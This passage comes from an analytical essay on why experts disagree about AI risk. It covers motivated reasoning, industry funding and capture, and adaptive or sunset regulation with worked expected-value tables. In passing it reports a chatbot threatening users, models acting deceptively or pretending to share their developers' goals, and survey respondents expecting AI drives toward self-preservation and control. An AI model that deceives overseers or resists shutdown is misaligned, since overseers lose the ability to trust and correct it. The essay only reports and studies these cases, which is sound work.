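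## The view that disagreement reflects interests and commitments

An employer's business, the hope of winning a grant or a position defended for years can influence an expert's opinion about a risk control. If many experts are influenced in this way, the spread of their opinions is a poor measure of how uncertain the facts are. An official who gives every expert equal weight is then partly giving weight to interests rather than evidence.

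The case for discounting some expert opinions is strongest when one side can pay to have its views expressed more often. Suppose a company gives grants to fifty researchers who already doubt that its product is dangerous. The doubters now publish more, attend more conferences and answer more surveys, so the field looks more divided even though nobody has lied or learned anything new. If officials respond to the division by waiting for more research, the company benefits, so it also has a reason to keep the question open.

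### How motives affect reasoning

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one has a stake in, often without noticing. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, describes how people who want a particular conclusion search their memory for facts and rules that support it, and try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They don't notice that wanting a different conclusion would have led them to different facts, so they keep an "illusion of objectivity". For example, someone who wants to believe they will succeed academically may remember more of their past successes than failures.

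Kunda also argues that people can't believe whatever they like. If they can't build a plausible case against an unwelcome conclusion, they often accept it. Motivated reasoning should therefore influence beliefs most where the evidence is thin or mixed, as it is for many risks from frontier AI.

People can also have a non-financial stake in a conclusion. Kahan (2017), in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, uses "identity-protective cognition" to mean people's tendency to credit or dismiss evidence according to what their group believes. On issues that provoke this tendency, the members of the public who are best at avoiding misconceptions about science are also the most polarised. In a passage that Econlib (2016) quotes, Kahan also says that people fit even "reports of expert opinion" to their group's position, so they may disagree about what experts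 think as well as about the risk.

Kahan's findings are mostly about the public, and AI researchers may behave differently. But in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan cites research showing that expert scientists are at least sometimes prone to motivated reasoning, and he warns readers against noticing it only in people who disagree with them.

Deliberate deception differs from motivated reasoning because a deceiver says things they don't believe. Deceivers sometimes leave documents showing that they didn't believe their own claims, while motivated reasoners sincerely deny any bias. An expert can therefore be biased without lying, so their sincerity doesn't prove that their judgement is sound.

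### The tobacco and climate precedents

Lawsuits eventually brought out documents showing that tobacco companies had deceived the public. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) recount the history in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. In 1954 the companies placed a full-page statement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those protecting public health. Privately, they had accepted the findings of studies linking smoking to lung cancer. They set up a research council, which by 1986 had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

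Much of the research the tobacco companies funded was good, but most of the money went to subjects other than the health effects of tobacco. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, refused any proposal that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and looked for ones that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. The companies could influence what scientists knew by choosing which questions to fund, without falsifying any results.

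In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace efforts to cast doubt on scientific evidence from tobacco to acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change. They found that a few of the same physicists took part in several of these disputes. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds distribute research money and later disputed the evidence on climate change. Oreskes and Conway attribute the campaigns largely to the physicists' politics. The physicists were committed anti-communists who saw environmental regulation as a threat to free markets. If this explanation is right, experts with strong political commitments can create as much doubt as those with a financial interest.

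Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, see a similar danger in AI policy. They note that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. They still want policy to follow evidence, but argue that governments should begin with rules that produce it. They propose 15 regulatory goals for doing so.

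The precedents fit some AI disputes better than others. By 1965 researchers had linked smoking to cancer in large studies of smokers, so continued denial was good evidence of bad faith. An AI catastrophe has not happened, so doubting a forecast of one is weaker evidence of bad faith than a tobacco executive's denial of a measured harm. The comparison is closer for harms that are already observable, such as fraud or biased hiring software.

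### Company money in AI research and policy

Abdalla and Abdalla examined the careers of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They found 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could establish. Of these, 19 (58%) had received a grant or award directly from a large technology company, and 32 had some financial tie, such as a past job or a graduate fellowship. They couldn't establish the funding of another 16.

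These figures show that company money is common in the field, but not that it changes anyone's conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare the views of funded and unfunded professors, and could hardly have done so when only one professor had no ties at all. Companies also don't seem to have singled out ethics researchers, because the share with direct funding was the same 58% among AI professors in general (48 of 83). Abdalla and Abdalla argue that researchers who need money will drift towards questions that funders like, whatever anyone intends, and they do not claim that the companies intend to influence academics. They point out that Google used the same reasoning when it questioned a critical group's research because the group had been funded by Oracle, which stood to gain from hurting Google.

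Industry can influence policy in other ways. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. In early 2024 they conducted 17 interviews with AI policy specialists, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, came up as an important channel in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13 and influence over academics in ten. Most interviewees worried that industry would obtain weak rules or none, but most also thought that companies had not yet captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

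One interviewee described companies supporting "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". As with the fifty researchers, nobody has to change their mind, so an investigator who looked only for people who had changed their opinions in exchange for support would find none.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles and found 249. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common arguments they recorded. They accept that the study doesn't measure how much capture occurs. Such a claim is also weak evidence of improper influence by itself, since someone may make it because it is true.

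### Accusations in both directions

Some critics accuse AI companies of understating risks to avoid regulation. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, said that many people in big companies were "downplaying the risk publicly" (Kumar, 2025, *'The people who control AI are oligarchs'*). He also told CBS News that the companies were "lobbying to get less AI regulation".

Others accuse companies of exaggerating risks to obtain regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The argument is that a large company can afford to comply with strict rules more easily than a start-up can, so a government that regulates out of fear may drive out the company's competitors. The Decoder reports that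 after Anthropic described a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher then at Meta, accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to shut out open models, whose weights anyone can download.

People who distrust the industry as a whole also make this charge. Ringer (2026) makes it in the title of an article, *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*. According to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026), the campaign group Public Citizen combined both charges when it criticised the industry for warning about AI-enabled cyberattacks after helping to block regulation.

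The investor Marc Andreessen made a related accusation against people who study AI safety, writing in a 2023 essay that safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers "are paid to be doomers". Philanthropists who worry about catastrophic risks have paid for much of the research on them, so a researcher who stops worrying may find it harder to get a grant. Abdalla and Abdalla make the same argument about company money, and both versions need the same evidence.

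Many of the accusers have interests too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies and executives whose accusations of capture seem self-serving, citing Andreessen and LeCun. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and Meta had released open models. Anthropic's defenders also have interests. Fortune (2025) reports that Reid Hoffman called the company "one of the good guys" while disclosing that his firm had invested in it.

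The July 2026 dispute over open models shows how hard it is to infer a position from an interest, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had much the same commercial interest but took different positions. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies selling closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged that a ban on open models would shield US companies like his from competition, but said "that has never been my goal". He opposed a ban and asked for mandatory safety tests of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) also reports that Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging the government not to restrict open models, while Anthropic did not.

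Some evidence counts against the claim that companies use safety rules to exclude rivals. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed using AI policy to affect competition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but describes technology companies as "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. Amodei says that Anthropic favours rules with exemptions for smaller companies (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

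However, the interviews are becoming outdated. One interviewee dismissed the idea because AI developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. By August 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, so it has a market position to protect.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that the accusation that AI company leaders invented the danger to sell products or exclude rivals is plainly false. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without a company affiliation, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Alexander also points out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is a strong reply to that accusation, but a weaker one to the claim that their warnings reflect long-standing commitments, since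 someone who has warned of a catastrophe for fifteen years would find it embarrassing to change their mind.

Critics can attribute any position a company takes on a rule to self-interest. If the company opposes the rule, they can say it is protecting its profits, and if it supports the rule, they can say it is excluding rivals. Both surely happen, but critics who want to use a company's position as evidence should say beforehand which position they expect its interests to produce.

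### Why a motive does not refute an argument

Amodei argues that open models are harder to keep safe because developers can't withdraw them or update their safeguards after releasing the weights. Anthropic would gain if officials acted on this argument, but that doesn't affect whether the claim is true, which anyone can check. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya separates the question of whether Anthropic's concerns are sound from the question of who would benefit. It considers the cybersecurity concerns credible and also says that restricting access may favour large companies.

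Experts' interests matter more when an official is weighing a panel's ratings than when the official is reading a technical argument with its evidence attached. If an expert puts a risk at 10% and gives no reasons, the official can only rely on the expert's judgement, and a stake in the answer is relevant to how reliable that judgement is. Most answers to surveys and forecasting studies are estimates given without reasons.

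### Three predictions

If interests and commitments cause much of the disagreement, experts' positions should correlate with who employs or funds them. Such a correlation would not be enough to show the cause, because researchers may choose between a safety organisation and a company according to how dangerous they already think AI is. In the OECD survey, people in the private sector were less keen than others on using computing power to select models for scrutiny, but the survey data cannot separate the effect of the job from the choice of job. A better test would be to follow the same people over time and see whether their views change when they change employers or lose a grant. Public comments on proposed rules offer another test, since organisations' interests are often easy to identify.

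The view also predicts that people will resist evidence against their position. Two honest experts who see the same strong result should usually both move in the direction it supports, though perhaps by different amounts. But honest experts may also move slowly. Kunda describes how critics in the 1970s reinterpreted supposed cases of motivated reasoning as ordinary reasoning from different prior beliefs. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could ask experts before a study which results would change their minds and by how much, then check whether they keep to their answers.

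Finally, if this view is right, experts will demand more proof from the other side than from their own. Researchers could test this by giving each expert one of two versions of a study, with identical methods but opposite results, and asking them to rate the methods. They would also have to ask what result each expert expected, because it is reasonable to examine a surprising result more closely.

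People on any side could apply a double standard. Some may want proof that AI is dangerous before they accept a rule, but no proof that the rule would harm innovation. Others may treat a company's warnings as expert testimony and its reassurances as marketing. Businesses sometimes call for evidence-based policy, yet Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) found in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* that businesses' comments on AI policy cite fewer sources than comments of equal length from universities or civil society groups.

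### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to have experts disclose their conflicts of interest. An official then knows that a conflict exists, but not how much it affected the expert's judgement. Disclosure can also backfire. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), people guessed how much money was in jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guesses were high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they inflated their advice further, and the people guessing did not discount it enough to compensate. Advising on AI policy is very different from estimating the value of coins in a jar, but the result is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

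Abdalla and Abdalla prefer to end or severely limit financial relationships between companies and academics. Birhane and colleagues draw on campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries, and recommend binding rules for contact between government and industry. But a rule strict enough to bar advice from anyone with a past tie to a large technology company would have excluded 32 of the 33 AI ethics professors whose funding Abdalla and Abdalla could establish. It would also exclude people who know how companies build and test their models. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma, in which lawmakers who know they lack expertise seek it from dominant companies that have a stake in the outcome.

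Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government and independent funding for AI research. Both measures would make officials less dependent on companies without excluding anyone, but they take longer and cost more than requiring disclosure forms. In the meantime, a government could let people with current conflicts of interest submit evidence and answer questions but not vote on the final advice.

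Officials can also ask experts to defend their judgements. Kunda reviews experiments in which people who expected to justify their conclusions to others reasoned more carefully and were less prone to several common biases. This worked only if they were told before they saw the evidence. However, the people in those experiments had no reason to prefer one conclusion over another, so the effect may be smaller for experts with an employer or reputation to protect.

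Discounting means giving less weight to an opinion because of the expert's interests. The right discount depends on what the expert would have said if the facts were different. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. An independent expert judges it correctly 80% of the time in either case. A company's own expert calls a safe model safe 98% of the time but also calls a dangerous model safe 60% of the time.

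| What the official hears | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| The independent expert calls it safe | 80% |
| The company's expert calls it safe | 62% |
| The company's expert calls it dangerous | 5% |

The third figure is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.60), or 62%. The company expert's reassurance is some evidence that the model is safe, though much weaker than the independent expert's. The company expert's warning is stronger evidence than anything the independent expert could say, because the company expert almost never calls a safe model dangerous. An official who ignored everyone with a conflict of interest would disregard that warning and leave their estimate at 50%.

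The calculation works only if the official knows whether the expert's interest favors overstating or understating the risk. If a company gains from frightening the government, as Sacks believes, its expert might often call safe models dangerous, and the warning would be much weaker evidence. Hinton and Sacks would adjust the same statement in opposite directions. An official who can't tell which of them is right has no good basis for adjusting the expert's estimate, and would do better to ask for test results that someone else can check.

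## The view that disagreement calls for rules that can be revised

On the third view, officials can adopt a rule for a limited time, collect evidence while it is in force, and then keep, change or drop it. They often don't need to decide first how much weight each estimate deserves, as officials who treat disagreement as uncertainty must, or which way experts' motives bias their views, as officials who suspect those motives must. Both tasks are hard, and officials may finish neither before a decision is due.

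Experts who disagree about a risk can still agree on a trial, which is the best argument for revisable rules. An expert who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and one who puts it at 1% are unlikely to support the same permanent law. But they may both accept a year of compulsory audits, and agree beforehand which results would justify continuing, because each expects to be proved right. Officials don't have to know which expert is right or whether either is biased. If the dispute is partly about values, the results won't settle it, but the losing side can make its case again when the rule is reviewed.

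### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the problem that revisable rules address. While a technology is new enough to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, explains that by then businesses and political groups have an interest in keeping the technology as it is. Countries, for example, put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up.

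Collingridge's main advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. As Genus and Stirling describe it, people should be able to discover a mistake quickly and fix it cheaply, and being wrong should cost little more than being right. If nobody knows what a correction would cost, options with low fixed costs are safer, because less money is lost when they fail. He also expected experts to disagree, and saw nothing wrong with scientists acting as advocates. He warned, among other things, against a few experts dominating a field. In the 1930s, for example, the findings of the leading authority on environmental lead came to determine a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

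*Social Control of Technological Risks* credits industrial democracies with managing many environmental and safety risks well despite this dilemma, partly because new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, still emits pollutants that chemists understand. But the article places AI among the harder cases, technologies so loosely defined that regulators may regulate the wrong thing. It also cautions that late regulation works only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible.

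### Ways to write a revisable rule

An adaptive rule includes fixed dates, triggers or powers for changing it as evidence arrives. Adaptive rules differ most in what happens if nobody acts.

| Design | What prompts a change | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Review date | Officials must reassess the rule by a set date | The rule stays |
| Sunset clause | The rule expires on a set date unless lawmakers renew it | The rule ends |
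| If-then rule | A model reaches a stated capability | The duty begins anyway, provided someone tests for the capability |
| Delegated definition | An agency updates a term such as "frontier model" | The old definition stays |

In an if-then commitment, a developer names a capability (X) and the safeguards (Y) that it must have ready once a model reaches X, and agrees to delay deployment if necessary (Karnofsky, 2024). Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents such commitments as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps people develop biological weapons, without slowing the technology unnecessarily. The capability thresholds in the OECD survey work in much the same way. A sceptic who doubts that models will ever reach X can accept the commitment because they expect it to restrict developers very little.

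People who want more evidence before regulating have proposed something much like a list of if-then commitments. Transformer, an AI newsletter, points out that a paper on "evidence-based policy" called for a blueprint matching possible conditions, including specific model capabilities, to policy responses. The two camps would still have to agree on the conditions and the responses, and the OECD survey found that experts are unsure which safeguards would be adequate.

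Planned adaptive regulation is more demanding. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) require both a prior commitment to re-evaluate a policy and a systematic effort to gather new facts for the re-evaluation. They examined 32 US initiatives for revising rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment, and only five qualified. They dropped more than half because they couldn't confirm that anyone had carried them out, or because the changes were minor. In a few other cases, agencies changed rules without learning anything new, while some agencies learned about their rules but didn't revise them. The highway safety agency, for example, studied the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used a study to adjust one.

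The fullest example is the national air quality standards, which the Environmental Protection Agency must review every five years. Agency staff summarise the research on a pollutant, and outside scientists check the summary before policy officials consider a new limit. Congress also funded a ten-year research programme on airborne particles to inform the coming reviews. The agency began by regulating visible smoke. As studies linked the worst health effects to smaller particles, it moved to regulating those under 10 micrometres across and later those under 2.5. The reviews often ran late, but McCray and colleagues doubt that the agency would have redefined the problem as readily without them.

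This kind of review needs staff and money. In the European Policy Delphi, Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep EU rules on AI adaptable. Of the 18 people who answered, 84% said it was important to have enough resources for enforcement, 78% said the same of powers to amend the law's details, and 61% of a definition of AI that doesn't depend on a particular technology. The panel was small, but its answers fit the US experience, where agencies often promised reviews that McCray and colleagues could find no sign of.

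### Rules that produce evidence

Some rules are useful mainly for what officials learn from them. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which can supply the missing evidence. Their 15 goals include registering frontier models, reporting the results of internal and outside risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

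Companies have reasons not to publish the evidence themselves, so officials who wait for it may not get it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help the other side in a lawsuit. They also note that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. If the law required companies to document risks, they could no longer choose to stay silent, though they could still write reports that reveal little. Two of the 15 goals address this by making the documents available to regulators and the public and by letting courts compare them with those of similar developers.

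Policymakers also have to decide what counts as evidence. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which followed in 2025, includes a section on evidence-based policymaking "beyond observed harms". It also draws on lessons from energy policy about useful simulations, and covers transparency, outside risk assessment and the reporting of adverse events. This broader standard is important for frontier AI because if only harms that had already happened counted as evidence, no government could justify acting to prevent a new kind of catastrophe.

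Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later, including by hiring experts, testing models and requiring reports. They argue that building this capacity takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will be too late. They describe the burden of one abandoned US reporting rule as about five companies each sending an email every few months. This understates the cost, since someone has to run the safety tests and check the security measures being reported, but the total is still small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

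### Measures that help either way

Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject the use of extinction probabilities in policy, reach a related position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think experts on AI risk are unlikely to reach a consensus, and that compromise policies may not work either. Restricting open models might help contain a superintelligent system but would concentrate power in a few companies, while making powerful AI widely available would have the opposite effects. They therefore recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does.

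They sort resilience measures into four groups and expect three to help however AI develops: strengthening democratic institutions such as the free press, building technical expertise in government, and setting up practical defences such as early warning systems and incident reporting. The fourth group, which includes promoting open models, would help if AI develops like earlier technologies but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise officials to pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

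The first three groups fit the case for revisable policy well, but the fourth fits it badly. An official who promotes open models and later regrets it can stop the next release but can't undo the earlier ones. By Collingridge's standard, a temporary limit on releases would be easier to correct, provided officials actually lifted it.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that they would. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they warn that governments trying to keep AI capabilities from spreading will need ever stronger powers. They think such restrictions can delay the spread by a few months at most, and that the urgent task is to prepare defences before it happens. But even broad agreement on a policy does not guarantee that governments will adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested too little in resilience,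 and that the US federal government has taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, where both camps agree.

### The example over five years

The earlier worked example shows how much the power to revise could be worth. In it, a control costing 3 units halves the risk of losing 100. There is a one-in-four chance that the risk is 20%, and otherwise it is 1%. Suppose that the costs and expected harms are spread evenly over five years, and that after one year a study settles which risk is right. The table compares four policies with never adopting the control.

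| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never adopt the control | 0 |
| Mandate it permanently | −0.125 |
| Mandate it now and drop it if the study finds a 1% risk | 1.375 |
| Wait for the study, then decide | 1.4 |

In the first year, the control costs 0.6 units and prevents 0.575 units of harm on average, a loss of 0.025. Over the other four years, it is worth 5.6 units if the risk is 20%. The chance of that is one in four, so the expected gain is 1.4 units. If the risk is 1%, the official drops the control, or never adopts it, and loses nothing more.

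The values of acting first and waiting differ by only 0.025, whereas being able to repeal the mandate adds 1.5 to the value of acting first. Whether the government will respond to the study therefore matters more than whether it regulates now or later, which experts might debate for years. Acting first is worth −0.125 if the government can't repeal the mandate, and waiting is worth 0 if it can't pass a law later. If repeal is certain to succeed but a new law has only an even chance of passing, waiting is worth 0.7, about half as much as acting first.

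Acting first becomes the better choice once about 21% of the expected harm falls in the first year. If half of it does, acting first is worth about 1.5 and waiting 0.65. Irreversible harm further strengthens the case for acting first if it also makes later action useless, for example because a dangerous model has already spread.

High fixed costs favor waiting. If companies have to spend all 3 units in the first year, dropping the mandate later saves nothing, so acting first is worth −0.125 and waiting is worth 1.25. This is why Collingridge preferred low fixed costs, and it suggests that provisional rules suit reporting duties better than controls that require expensive new facilities.

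Researchers might also be unable to tell which risk estimate is right without data that only the mandate would provide. Waiting would then be worth 0, because the study would never happen. Casper and colleagues worry about this situation. But a cheap reporting duty might supply the same data, and the official could then decide on the full control a year later. That would be worth nearly 1.4, minus the cost of the reports.

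All these figures assume that one study can settle the question in a year. A slower or less reliable study would reduce the value of both provisional policies.

### Delay under another name

Opponents of a rule can promise to review the evidence later as a way to avoid acting now, and if-then commitments are open to the same suspicion. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes commitments someone might have written in 2020, such as one to pause AI development if models seemed deceptive or pretended to share their developers' goals. Models have since done these things or come close, and the post calls for companies to pause now.

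Nobody had made these commitments in 2020, so companies didn't break a promise, and it is easy to choose a trigger after the event. But the post does identify a real weakness, which is that people tend to get used to each new capability as it arrives. A trigger that sounded alarming five years earlier may seem ordinary when a model reaches it. Writing the trigger into law beforehand, with a test and a stated consequence, makes it harder to dismiss.

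A provisional policy also differs from delay if some duty starts immediately. An official can check this by asking what companies will have to do next month that they don't have to do now. Casper and colleagues criticise the milestones in one proposal for evidence-based policy, such as research on the added risk from AI, because nobody could tell when researchers had met them. A review clause should likewise specify what evidence would change the rule. Otherwise, either side can claim that the evidence is still insufficient.

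### Uncertainty for business

IRGC's *A short introduction to 'Planned Adaptive Regulation'* (2015), written for a conference of the International Risk Governance Council, concedes that periodic revision might make rules less predictable and discourage investment. A company planning a data centre, for example, wants to know which rules will apply in ten years. But the paper argues that the technology will change anyway, so a supposedly final rule will become more and more outdated until high costs or a crisis force an abrupt overhaul. Companies, it says, can plan for a scheduled review more easily than for such an overhaul.

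The reply is only partly convincing, because a company that knows the review date knows when the rule might change but not how. Lawmakers could reduce this uncertainty by fixing some parts of the rule and limiting how much the others can change, but the fixed parts may become outdated. For example, the bill SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and Winter and Bullock think its drafters probably added that figure to reassure start-ups. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after reportedly spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but the bill's cut-off would still have looked outdated. An agency could have updated the cut-off faster than a legislature, but start-ups would have had less certainty.

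### Rules that move only one way

Some critics fear that temporary controls will only get stricter, because officials can use the information from required reports to justify a ban, and an agency with staff and a budget has reasons to keep its powers. Casper and colleagues answer that reporting would lead to stricter rules only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. This is a good answer to the objection about reporting, but it doesn't address the agency's interest in expanding.

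Others fear that rules will only get weaker, because a sunset clause lets opponents remove a rule by blocking its renewal. In practice, the Environmental Protection Agency tightened some air standards after its reviews and relaxed others. US restrictions on encryption software, which Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a warning about government overreach, ended after court rulings and executive action. These cases show that officials can reverse a rule, though not that they usually do. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect, one of their reasons for not adopting heavy rules early.

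The default determines which mistake is more likely to last. In the worked example, if lawmakers have only an even chance of acting on the study, whatever it finds, a mandate that stays unless they repeal it is worth 0.625, and one that ends unless they renew it is worth 0.675. The values are close because keeping a useless control would lose about as much value, on average, as dropping a valuable one. If one mistake would be much worse than the other, lawmakers should choose the default that guards against it.

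### Lobbying at each review

Every review gives companies another chance to weaken a rule, and a large company can take part in all of them while a small campaign group may manage only one. Tran and colleagues describe "information capture", in which regulated parties gain control over a decision through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. Frequent reviews of a technical subject make this easier. If experts' disagreement already reflects their interests, more reviews could also give them more reason to keep disagreeing.

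One defence, used in the air quality reviews, is to have outside scientists assess the evidence before policy officials discuss what to do about it. Lawmakers can also state in advance which results would tighten or loosen the rule, so that companies have less to argue about afterwards. Letting an agency revise the rule avoids a new fight in the legislature each time, but companies will then lobby the agency, whose officials voters can't remove. *Social Control of Technological Risks* favours more such delegation and accepts that it would shift some authority from elected bodies to technical ones.

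Permanent rules attract lobbying as well. Companies focus their lobbying on the original decision, when officials have the least evidence to check their claims against, and any exemption the companies win may last for decades.

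## Does the answer depend on which experts are asked?

All three views assume that the measured disagreement exists in the field as a whole, but some of it could come from whom researchers choose to ask. Researchers who recruit from safety organisations will probably find more worry about catastrophe than those who recruit from machine-learning conferences. If they recruit from both, how divided the panel looks will depend partly on how many people come from each. This is a selection effect, which arises when the way people enter a sample is related to the opinions being measured.

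### Two sets of beliefs

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 academics, industry staff and safety researchers, about a tenth of the 1,090 people contacted. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and said how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning.

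People who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off a misbehaving system. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field describes these as two distinct worldviews, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. But the correlations only show that these beliefs tend to go together, and many respondents could hold some of each. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

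Many respondents didn't know the safety concepts. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. Respondents less familiar with the term were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer.

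A few safety researchers may account for much of this correlation. Their average rating for the statement that risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among industry staff. The percentages Field reports for each occupation fit a sample of 86 people, including only eight safety researchers, and most of the eight came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. If the eight scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, a rough calculation from Field's figures gives a correlation of about −0.17, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other respondents.

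### Does familiarity cause concern?

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting its arguments. If so, much of the disagreement comes from a lack of information, and a reading list might reduce it. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read that literature, and anyone who takes a job at a safety organisation will pick up its vocabulary. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, yet it would be unfair to conclude that their concern comes from ignorance of engineering. Field's suggestion rests on the same kind of evidence.

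Field's survey included an experiment that tested more directly whether learning the arguments about AI risk makes people worry. Each respondent read one of four texts, assigned at random. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not discuss existential risk. If the arguments cause worry, those who read the warnings should have become more concerned than those who read the article. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, and the reading took under five minutes, so the result counts against a large, immediate effect but not against a slower one.

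*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a similar association in a much larger survey, run in October 2023. Researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median 9% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues accept that people may think about a risk because it already concerns them. A proper test of whether studying the risk raises people's estimates would randomly assign researchers to a long course on AI safety or another subject, then question both groups a year later.

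### What broader surveys asked about policy

Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 responded, about 15% of those reached. The survey is old for this field, but it shows the views of a group made up mostly of people who are not safety specialists. Seventy per cent wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. They were split on the speed of AI progress. When asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower, 39% chose faster and 27% chose no change. In the surveys of controls, respondents also agreed more on gathering knowledge than on holding AI back.

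*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) at first appears to give quite different results. The survey, published in March 2026, ran in June and July 2024 and received 4,260 usable responses from 99,516 invitations. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% of respondents named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that AI safety gives to long-term risks, and criticise Grace and colleagues for asking about extinction in a way that leaves little room for other concerns.

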